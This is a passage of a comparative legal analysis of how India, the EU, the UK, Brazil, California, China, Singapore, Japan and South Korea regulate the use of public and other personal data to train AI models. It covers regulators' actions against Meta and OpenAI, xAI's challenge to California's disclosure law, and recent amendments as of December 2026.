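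The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and, according to press reports, annulled the Italian authority's decision a year later. It is unclear whether the authority has appealed. OpenAI had meanwhile opened an office in Ireland, so the authority passed the question of any continuing breaches to the Irish commission. The lasting results of the Italian case are the notices and the objection form, which OpenAI introduced within a month of the order.

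### Brazil's suspension of Meta's training

On 2 July 2024, days after Meta's new privacy policy took effect in Brazil, the country's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts for AI training, with a fine of R$50,000 for each day it failed to comply. The ANPD doubted that Meta could rely on legitimate interests for posts containing sensitive data, since Brazilian law, like the GDPR, does not allow that ground for such data. It also found that Meta had told users too little, made objecting too difficult and failed to protect children.

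The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August, after Meta agreed to a compliance plan. Meta had to notify users in its apps and by email, and provide a simpler objection form that people without accounts could also use. It could not train on the data of anyone under eighteen until the ANPD finished its inquiry. It could still train on the posts of adults who ignored the notices.

The ANPD thus accepted legitimate interests as a legal basis in practice, although it had questioned that basis in July. It did not explain how Meta would keep information about every adult's health or religion out of the data. The suspension mainly changed how easily people could refuse.

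### Release dates, and what users in India were offered

Meta also delayed its chatbot, Meta AI, in the places where regulators intervened. In June 2024 it said that without local data it could offer Europeans only a second-rate product. It eventually launched a more limited version in Europe, before it began training on European posts.

| | Training on public posts | Way to refuse | Launch of Meta AI |
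|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Paused June 2024, began May 2025 | Objection form, notices | March 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Paused June 2024, plan resumed September 2024 | Objection form, notices | October 2024 |
| Brazil | Suspended July 2024, suspension lifted August 2024 | Simpler objection form, notices, minors excluded | October 2024 |
| India | No regulatory pause | Making posts private, no equivalent form apparent | June 2024 |

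Indian users got Meta's chatbot about nine months before Europeans did, but Meta does not appear to have offered them the objection form that it gave Europeans. No Indian regulator could demand one, because the DPDP Act's duties were not in force and the 2011 rules do not treat freely available information as sensitive.

India's consent rule, which takes effect in May 2027, will change little for a user's posts about herself, because the public-data exclusion covers them, but it will matter for other people in her photographs. Meta can ask the user for consent, but it often cannot ask a person in the picture who has no account. In Europe, Meta can use such pictures without asking first if it applies safeguards and lets people object. Applied strictly, the Indian rule would therefore restrict Meta's use of photographs more than European law does.

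### The EU's Digital Omnibus

According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The amendment would state expressly that developers can rely on legitimate interests to train AI.

EU governments changed their minds about the new article during 2026. They opposed it in April, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported. In September, industry groups complained in the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), published by the Hungarian technology association IVSZ, that the latest draft recognised legitimate interests as a ground for AI development only in a recital, an explanatory passage with no binding force of its own. They warned that countries would interpret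 the law differently, but welcomed the draft's exception for sensitive data that developers process only incidentally.

The Council, which represents the governments, agreed its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It restored the article as Article 88bis. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the article would allow companies to rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI systems and models. Safeguards and the right to object would apply whatever legal ground the company used. Sensitive data could be present only incidentally, and a company that found any would have to delete it or, if deletion were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

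The privacy group noyb (2026) calls this a "digital expropriation" and argues that the text assumes companies' interests override people's rights, and that the promised safeguards only repeat existing law. Cornelißen argues that the balancing test remains, because Article 88bis refers to Article 6(1)(f), which contains it. That seems the better reading. Even so, the article would make it harder to argue that AI training is too intrusive to qualify at all. Extending the right to object would add a little to existing law, since the present right does not cover, for example, processing based on a contract.

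Some of the people who would apply the rule also oppose it. Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services opposed allowing AI development without prior consent. The sample is small and covers one industry, but the opposition is notable because the respondents' employers might benefit from the change.

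None of this is law as of December 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although noyb says Germany supported it. Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Parliament and the Council must then negotiate a common text with the Commission's help, so the present GDPR will probably still apply when the main duties under India's law begin in May 2027.

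### The UK since the 2025 Act

In December 2024 the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, concluded that legitimate interests was the only legal ground available for training generative AI on scraped personal data, given how developers then worked. It expected developers to explain why they could not use another source, such as data licensed from publishers that had dealt with the people concerned.

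The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 left this position largely unchanged. It created a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, such as national security, emergencies and preventing crime, for which an organisation can skip the balancing test. AI training is not on the list. Ministers can add to it, but only for certain public-interest aims, so adding commercial chatbots would be hard to defend.

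The Act also defines scientific research to include commercial research, a point India's Act leaves open. Research status relaxes some rules on notice and reuse for UK developers, but they still need a legal ground for processing personal data.

Most of the Act's data protection changes took effect in February 2026. The regulator has been revising its AI guidance to reflect them and has promised a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The code does not appear to be in force yet, so the December 2024 position remains the best guide for developers.

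### The EU's public summary of training content

People cannot object to training they do not know about. The EU's AI Act of 2024, which is separate from the GDPR, partly addresses this problem. Article 53 requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. This requirement also covers open models and companies based outside the EU, so an Indian developer that releases its model there must comply.

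The Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. The developer has to give:

- the types of content, such as text or images, and roughly how much of each it used
- the main public datasets, and whether it licensed or otherwise obtained private ones
- the names of its crawlers, when they collected data, and the most heavily scraped web domains
- whether it used data from its own customers or services, or text generated by other models
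- what it did to respect copyright objections and remove illegal content.

Large developers must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content scraped. Smaller companies can list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large developer that crawled a million domains would have to list 100,000. That list would include a big forum but almost certainly not the Nagpur clinic's small site. The summary doesn't identify individual pages or people, so the Pune teacher could learn from it that a developer scraped her forum but not whether it copied her posts.

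The duty has applied to new models since August 2025. Developers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission enforces the duty through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it does not appear to have fined anyone over a summary yet. The amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 confirmed the AI Office's role in supervising AI systems whose developer made the underlying general-purpose model, as Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* explains.

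Indian law imposes no similar duty. But a summary published for Europe must be public, so an Indian user can read it to learn whether the company trained on its customers' data. She might then cite it in a complaint to the Board about training on her chats without consent.

### Whether developers judge their own case

Under legitimate interests, the company that wants the data makes the first decision on whether its interest prevails. It usually does so in private, since the EDPB encourages companies to publish the balancing test but does not require it. When Meta resumed its UK plan in 2024, the regulator stressed that it had not approved the training and that Meta had to ensure and demonstrate compliance.

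Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) argues that safeguards make the problem worse. Adding output filters can help a developer pass the balancing test, but the filters only stop the model from showing data that it still holds. The test then measures how much effort the developer has made instead of how people are affected.

However, the developer's decision is only provisional. The developer has to prove its case if a regulator or court asks, and the Irish and Brazilian regulators both made Meta wait and change its terms. Filtering a model's answers can also reduce the harm that matters most to many people, which is strangers seeing their data. But filters do nothing once a developer publishes a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama. In such cases, a regulator should give developers credit for removing data before training and very little for filtering answers.

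Regulators have also had to find out in time. Meta announced its plans and had millions of users to notify, so regulators could step in before training began. Italy acted on ChatGPT four months after OpenAI had released it. Regulators may never notice a smaller company that quietly buys a scraped dataset.

India's rules do not remove this problem, because a developer there will also decide for itself whether the people on a page published their own data, and as of December 2026 the Board has no members to check its answer. That question is mostly factual, so a company has less room to favour itself than when it weighs its profits against someone else's privacy. But if the exclusion applies, the person has no right under the Act to object, however much the training harms her.

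## Laws with special rules for public data or AI training: the United States, China, Singapore, Japan and South Korea

India is one of several countries with a separate rule for personal data that anyone can see. California, like India, exempts much of this data from its privacy law. China lets companies use it until the person refuses, and Singapore doesn't require consent but keeps most other duties. Japan and South Korea passed amendments in 2026 that let developers train on some personal data without consent, though neither amendment was in force in December 2026.

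Suppose a developer scrapes ten million public profiles from a professional networking site to train a large language model. One belongs to a nurse who has described her career, posted her photograph and mentioned that she has epilepsy. A former colleague has added an unsolicited comment about her divorce. Anyone can open the page without logging in.

If she lives in India, the Act will not cover what she published about herself, including her epilepsy. It will cover the colleague's comment, and from May 2027 the developer will need her consent to train on it. The answer is different if she lives in one of the other five countries.

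### The United States has no general federal law

Congress has never passed a general law on how companies use personal data, but it has legislated for particular kinds, such as medical records that hospitals and insurers hold and data that websites collect from children under thirteen. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, can also act against unfair or deceptive practices. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete the facial recognition models it had built with users' photographs, after alleging that the company had misled those users. It is unclear whether India's Board could make such an order. The Everalbum case, which depended on what the company had told its customers, also differs from that of a developer that scrapes the nurse's page without telling her anything.

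The US federal law against computer hacking gives little help to people whose public profiles are scraped. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a federal appeals court held in 2022 that collecting pages open to everyone probably did not break that law. LinkedIn later won because hiQ had breached its user agreement. As in India, the site has a better claim against the scraper than the people in the profiles do.

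### California's exclusion for publicly available information

About twenty US states have their own general privacy laws. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) covers for-profit companies that do business in the state and either have yearly revenue above about $25 million or trade heavily in personal data. A university or a small start-up could scrape the profiles without being covered by the Act.

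The CCPA's definition of personal information leaves out anything "publicly available". California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2025), a proposal to narrow the exclusion, reprints its three categories:

- information lawfully made available from government records
- information that a business has a reasonable basis to believe the person, or widely distributed media, lawfully made available to the public
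- information from someone to whom the person disclosed it, if she did not restrict it to a specific audience.

The definition also leaves out truthful, lawfully obtained information on a matter of public concern.

The Indian Act exempts personal data only if the person it describes made it public or someone had a legal duty to do so. California's CCPA also exempts data published by the news media and sometimes by friends. The Indian Act therefore covers a newspaper's report of a trader's arrest, but the CCPA does not. The CCPA probably does not cover the wedding guest's photograph either, if she posed for it and set no limit on who could see it. For official records, California requires only that the government released them lawfully, whereas India requires a duty to publish.

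California also protects a developer that is mistaken about who published a page, if it had a reasonable basis for its belief. Mahoney (2026), in *Legislative Update and Authorization of Agency Positions on Pending Legislation*, a memo for the board of the state's privacy regulator, overstates the problem by objecting that this lets companies escape the law "simply by asserting a belief". But a company that scrapes millions of pages will rarely have to show what it believed about any one of them.

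Mahoney makes a stronger objection to the third category. People share information with companies hundreds of times a day and seldom get a chance to restrict it, so the lack of a restriction is poor evidence that they meant it to be public. The bill would have deleted that category and the reasonable-belief test. A state Assembly committee held the bill back on 13 August 2026, so both remain law.

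Under California's CCPA, biometric information that a business collects without the person's knowledge never counts as publicly available. If the developer converts the nurse's public photograph into facial measurements without the nurse's knowledge, the CCPA covers those measurements. India's exclusion for public data has no such exception.

Whether the exclusion applies matters less in California than in India, because the CCPA does not generally require consent for collecting and using data. It gives people rights to find out what data a company holds about them, correct it, stop its sale and limit the use of sensitive information. The right to deletion covers only data the company collected from the person herself, which leaves out most scraped data. A separate law lets Californians ask every data broker to delete their data with a single request, but a developer that trains its own model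 without selling the data is unlikely to be a broker. The developer can therefore train on the nurse's whole page. If the colleague's comment is outside the exclusion, the nurse can ask to see it and have mistakes corrected.

The CCPA also states that personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The Indian Act leaves this question open. Under California law, a model that can reproduce a patient's phone number from a leaked list therefore holds personal information. The wording does not settle whether the model is still "capable" of outputting the number once a filter blocks it.

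California's constitutional right to privacy goes further than India's by binding private organisations as well as the government, as the state's highest court held in *Hill v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (1994). But a claimant must show a reasonable expectation of privacy and a serious invasion of it, which would be hard for someone with a public profile.

### AB 2013 and xAI's lawsuit

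Since 1 January 2026, a Californian law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI that Californians can use to publish information about their training data. According to *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026), developers must post this documentation on their own websites. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) reports that it must include the sources of the data, when the developer collected it and whether collection continues. Developers must also disclose whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information.

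The last item is less informative than it looks, because AB 2013 uses the CCPA's definition of personal information. If all ten million profiles count as publicly available, the developer can truthfully state that its data contains no personal information. The nurse would learn more from the list of sources if it named the networking site. But the law requires only a high-level summary, so she could not learn from the list whether the developer copied her page.

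xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general in late 2025 to stop the law. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that the company relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution. Under the Fifth, it argues that forced disclosure takes its property, namely trade secrets about its data. In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that the court accepted xAI's right to sue but found the property claim too abstract. To succeed, the company had to show that the information it would have to publish really was a trade secret.

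The ruling did not settle whether the law is valid. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), the judge wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but a company that wants a law suspended must show that it is likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the court did not find the law constitutional.

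xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July 2026 outside groups filed briefs supporting the state. One of them, the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that people need this information to make decisions as consumers and citizens. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet, so developers have to comply in the meantime.

### China: use until the person refuses

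China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, covers public data but does not always require consent for its use. Article 13 lets companies process, within a reasonable scope, information that people have disclosed themselves or that someone else has lawfully disclosed. Under Article 27, a company must stop if the person clearly refuses, and must get consent first if the processing will have a major effect on that person's rights and interests.

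The law does not define a reasonable scope. The nurse described her career so that employers could find her, so a recruiter who reads the description is using it as she intended. Training a language model is a different use, but it does not single her out, so the developer can reasonably argue that it is within scope. That argument is weaker for her epilepsy, because Article 29 requires separate consent for sensitive information, including health information. The law does not specify whether that requirement still applies once the person has made the information public.

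Using the comment about her divorce probably requires her consent, because a colleague who reveals a private matter without permission has not disclosed it lawfully. A legitimate newspaper report about her hospital would count as lawfully disclosed. China's rule therefore covers more published material than India's exclusion, but less than California's.

Before the law took effect, courts disagreed about whether people could stop companies from republishing court judgments that named them. In 2019 a Suzhou court held that a company could republish public judgments but had to stop when a man named in them objected. In 2021 a Beijing court rejected a similar claim, giving more weight to the public interest in open judgments. Article 27 now favours the person who objects, but she can object only if she knows her data is being used for training. The law has a general duty to inform people and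 makes no express exception for scraped data, but a developer can hardly contact everyone whose data it has scraped.

The government added rules for AI in August 2023. Article 7 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services requires providers to train on data from lawful sources and respect intellectual property. If the data includes personal information, providers need consent or another ground that the law allows. The article creates no new ground, so developers still depend on the rule for disclosed information. Providers must also work to make their training data more accurate, objective and diverse. The Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a laboratory that does not offer its model to the public there, but the privacy law still does.

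In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document saying that developers should sample each source before collecting from it and reject the source if more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful, which in China includes much political speech. Developers should also not collect pages that a site has closed to crawlers, or data about people who have refused. Since January 2025, a regulation on network data has also required companies to delete or anonymise personal information that their crawlers unavoidably collected, if the companies do not need it or lack any required consent.

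Under Article 19 of the Measures, providers must explain the sources, size and types of their training data to officials who inspect them, and need not tell the public. A Chinese regulator may therefore know much more about a model's data than an Indian one, but the nurse would know no more than she would in India.

China's privacy law also covers government bodies. They can process data without consent, but only as far as their legal duties require. In practice this gives people little protection from the State, because Chinese courts, unlike Indian courts applying the proportionality test, cannot strike down a law that authorises surveillance.

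### Singapore: an exception to consent only

Singapore's law covers a person's data even when she has published it. The *Personal Data Protection Act 2012* defines publicly available data as data "generally available to the public". A company can collect, use and disclose such data without consent, but it must still keep the data secure, delete it when it is no longer needed, and use it only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate.

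Singapore's law applies the same rule no matter who published the data, so the developer can use the colleague's comment as well as the nurse's own posts, unless a reasonable person would think it inappropriate to train a model on gossip about a divorce. Like India's law, it has no separate category for sensitive data, so it doesn't give special treatment to information about the nurse's epilepsy.

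The definition also includes what others can observe "by reasonably expected means" when a person appears at a place or event open to the public. A company that photographs people at a rally could therefore argue that their faces are publicly available, although this argument is weak under the Indian Act.

Singapore's main data protection rules do not apply to business contact information, such as a work telephone number, unless the person gave it solely for personal purposes. They would therefore probably not cover the numbers on the Nagpur clinic's page, provided these were for work, and the developer would not need to find out whether the doctors or a clerk had supplied them.

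On 20 July 2026 the regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission, issued guidelines on generative AI. According to Rahmat Lim's *PDPC issues Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI* (2026), developers can rely on the exception to scrape pages that anyone can open without restriction. For pages behind a "digital barrier", such as a paywall or a login, the developer must consider what the barrier is for, whom it keeps out, how hard it is to pass and whether the same data is freely available elsewhere. If it is reasonably arguable that the data is not public, the developer must record its reasoning and show the record to the regulator on request.

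Singapore's regulator may consider data public even when access to it is restricted. Drew Network Asia's *Advisory guidelines on use of personal data in generative AI* (2026) describes examples from the June draft, including data on a news site with a few free articles, an official register that charges a fee, and a large forum that anyone can join by registering. On that approach, the 40,000-member Telegram group that is hard to classify under Indian law would probably count as public in Singapore.

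The guidelines advise people who don't want their data scraped to put up barriers. This advice suits someone who runs a website, but the nurse does not control the networking site. Singapore gives her no right to object to the training. She can ask to see her data and to have mistakes corrected, even after the developer has used it. The regulator expects developers to remove inaccurate data before the next round of training where reasonable, and to adopt ways of removing it from finished models as the techniques improve. Until then, developers can consider output filters.

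For data that users give a company, Singapore's rules are closer to India's. To obtain consent for training, the company has to state that it will train AI, and a notice that mentions only "new product development" is not enough. Stephenson Harwood's *Singapore's PDPC issues new advisory guidance on use of personal data* (2026) adds that a company cannot refuse to serve people who decline, unless it reasonably needs the training to provide the service. The Indian Act probably leads to the same result, but only through an argument about the word "unconditional".

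Singapore also has exceptions to consent that India lacks. PDPC's *PDPA's Framework for the Collection, Use and Disclosure of Personal Data* (2021) lists exceptions for legitimate interests, business improvement and research. For example, a bank there might use old support chats without new consent to improve its help desk, if it could not reasonably do so with anonymous data.

The guidelines are advisory, but Rajah & Tann's *Navigating the Collection and Use of Personal Data in Generative AI Development* (2026) expects them to play a key role when the regulator decides whether a company has broken the law. They do not constrain public agencies, because the Act exempts those agencies from its main duties. Agencies follow an internal policy instead. The version in Smart Nation's *Government Personal Data Protection Policies* (2020) lets them collect or use personal data without consent if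 this is "necessary in the public interest".

### Japan: consent for sharing and sensitive data

Japanese law generally lets a company collect and use personal data without consent if it specifies its purpose and makes it known. According to A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026), the main situations that require consent include collecting sensitive information, giving personal data to another company, sending it abroad and changing the stated purpose.

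The developer can therefore train on the nurse's career and her colleague's comment about her divorce once it has announced that purpose. Her epilepsy is sensitive information, but the current law waives consent for sensitive facts that the person has made public herself, or that bodies such as newspapers and government offices have published. The waiver would not apply if the colleague had written about her epilepsy instead of her divorce. In June 2023, Japan's regulator warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive information without consent, and to remove as much of it as possible before training. Legal 500's *Proposed Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information* identifies this as one of the legal uncertainties that the new reform seems meant to address.

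Japan's parliament passed the reform on 10 July 2026. It creates an exception for producing statistics and similar analysis, including AI training. According to IBA's *Japan's 2025–2026 reforms of health data, AI and clinical research*, which describes the bill, companies will be able to collect publicly available sensitive information for this purpose and pass it on without consent. They must publish what they are doing and sign a written agreement with the recipient. A&O Shearman adds that the risk to individuals must be low, and that the recipient may not pass the data on or use it for anything else.

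How much this helps a chatbot developer depends on rules the regulator has not yet written. The exception covers analysis that does not concern particular people. A model fits that description if it has learned general patterns of language from the profiles, but not if it answers questions about the nurse's epilepsy. To rely on the exception, developers may therefore have to show that their models do not reproduce personal details.

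The reform also adds protections. A company that extracts facial measurements from photographs will have to inform people in advance, and they can make it stop even if it has broken no rule. Children under sixteen will get new rights. The regulator will be able to impose a financial penalty, but only if the company received money or something else of value for the violation, more than 1,000 people were affected and the harm was significant. The penalty will equal what the company received. A developer that misuses data to build its own model, without selling the data, may argue that it received nothing for the violation.

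Most of the reform will start on a date chosen by the cabinet, by 17 July 2028 at the latest, so India's main duties may well take effect first. Stronger criminal penalties start on 17 January 2027. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development*, several opposition parties voted against the reform because they feared it could disadvantage the public.

Japan's law also applies to government bodies, under a separate chapter. They may hold personal data only for functions the law gives them, with exceptions for matters such as criminal investigations.

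### South Korea: a regulator's approval

South Korean law lets a company process personal data without consent if its legitimate interests clearly outweigh the person's rights, a slightly stricter version of the European test. In July 2024 the regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), accepted that AI developers can use this ground for public data. In 2016 the Supreme Court had rejected a law professor's claim against a company that sold access to a profile of him copied from his university's website. The court reasoned that he could be taken to have agreed to such use when he made the information public.

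The developer can probably collect the nurse's career history on this ground if it adds safeguards. Collecting the comment about her divorce is harder to justify. The developer should filter out information about her epilepsy, because the law requires separate consent or specific legal authority for health data. The nurse can ask where the developer got her data and, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), request that it delete the data or stop processing it.

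The 2026 amendment instead deals with how a company can train on data it already holds. Scatter Lab, a Korean start-up, trained its chatbot Lee Luda on private messages that about 600,000 people had given to another of its apps. The company's privacy policy mentioned developing new services, but the regulator found in 2021 that this was not enough to inform people about the chatbot, and fined the company about 103 million won.

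The National Assembly passed the amendment on 20 August 2026. BKL's *National Assembly Passes PIPA Amendment* (2026) sets out three conditions for using lawfully collected data to develop AI beyond its original purpose:

- it would be difficult to develop the AI with anonymised or pseudonymised data, the latter being data with names replaced by codes
- the company has the required safeguards
- the project serves the public interest, protects people's interests or promotes social benefit, and the risk to people is clearly low.

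PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026) summarizes the conditions more loosely, making difficulty with altered data and public interest look like alternatives. BKL goes through the text article by article and says a company must meet every condition, so its account is more reliable on this point.

The company also needs the regulator's approval. The regulator decides which parts of the privacy law to lift, including the rules on sensitive data, and can attach conditions. It must publish who applied, the main points it reviewed and a summary of any risk assessment. If the company breaks a condition, or fails without good reason to start within six months, the regulator must restrict the processing.

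The Indian bank with 60,000 old support chats would find it hard to qualify. It does not clearly need the original chats, because it could strip the names from most of them or have staff write examples. A better help desk would also mainly benefit the bank. A system that detects fraudsters from call audio would have a stronger case, because altering the recordings could remove information needed to train the model. South Korea has already allowed such a project under a temporary exemption scheme.

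According to BKL, the amendment covers only the reuse of data that a company has lawfully collected, so it will not help the developer scrape new profiles. Civic groups opposed even this reuse, and Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI personal-data carve-out faces pushback ahead of expected passage*, reported their last attempt to stop companies from training on identifiable data without consent. Their concern is reasonable, because "social benefit" is a broad phrase and a regulator that wants to promote AI may read it generously. Publishing each approval at least lets critics check how the regulator applies the phrase.

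The amendment takes effect six months after its formal promulgation, so it cannot start before late February 2027. The privacy law also applies to public bodies, but it exempts data for national security analysis from most of its rules.

### Where India is looser and where it is stricter

India gives less protection than most of these countries to personal data that people publish about themselves. If the nurse's post about her epilepsy is on an open page, the Indian Act gives her no rights over it. In Singapore she could see and correct it, in China she could refuse its use, and in South Korea the developer would need separate consent or specific legal authority to use it. California's law is the closest to India's, but its exclusion for public data does not cover facial measurements made without her knowledge.

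India is stricter than the other countries about what people publish about others. All the other countries let a developer use at least some news reports or friends' posts without consent, while in India the developer needs the consent of everyone whom the report or post identifies. India is also stricter about data that a company already holds, because its list of legitimate uses is closed. Singapore and South Korea allow some uses of such data without consent, and Japan often does not require consent.

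India does not require training-data disclosures like those required by California and the European Union. Section 17(5) of its data protection law also lets the government exempt companies without stating criteria, whereas South Korea's regulator must apply fixed conditions and publish its decisions.

The comparison with Singapore is closer for public bodies. Indian ministries will still have duties on data security and accuracy that Singapore's law does not impose on its agencies. But India's government can exempt a security agency from the whole Act.

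The table shows the law in December 2026, except that the row for India gives the rules that start in May 2027.

| Jurisdiction | Is public data covered? | Ground for training without consent | Can a person object? | Must developers disclose training data? | How far is the State exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Not if the person published it or the law required publication | None needed for excluded data; otherwise research or a narrow legitimate use | Can withdraw consent; no right over excluded data | No | Broad exceptions; the government can exempt security agencies completely |
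| European Union | Yes | Legitimate interests | Yes, unless the company shows compelling grounds | Yes, a public summary for general-purpose models | Covered; separate rules for police, and national security is outside |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Legitimate interests | Yes, unless the company shows compelling grounds | No general duty | Covered; separate rules for police and intelligence agencies |
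| Brazil | Yes, but no consent needed if the person clearly made it public | Legitimate interests, or the rule for public data | Yes, if the processing breaks the law | No general duty | Covered, except for public security, defence and criminal investigation |
| United States (California) | Mostly not | None generally needed | Can stop the sale of covered data, but not training in general | Yes, a public summary; xAI's appeal is pending | Outside the CCPA; other laws cover federal and state agencies |
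| China | Yes | Reasonable use of lawfully disclosed data | Yes, by clearly refusing | Only to officials during inspections | Covered on paper; no consent needed for legal duties |
| Singapore | Yes | Public availability, legitimate interests, business improvement or research | No, but can ask for access and correction | No, but must justify doubtful cases to the regulator | Public agencies exempt from the main duties |
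| Japan | Yes | A specified purpose; the new exception for sharing and sensitive data starts by July 2028 | Only in certain cases, such as likely harm | No general duty; the new exception will require some publication | Covered by a separate chapter, with exceptions |
| South Korea | Yes | Legitimate interests; reuse with the regulator's approval from 2027 | Can ask the company to stop | No general duty; the regulator will publish approvals | Covered, except for most rules on national security data |
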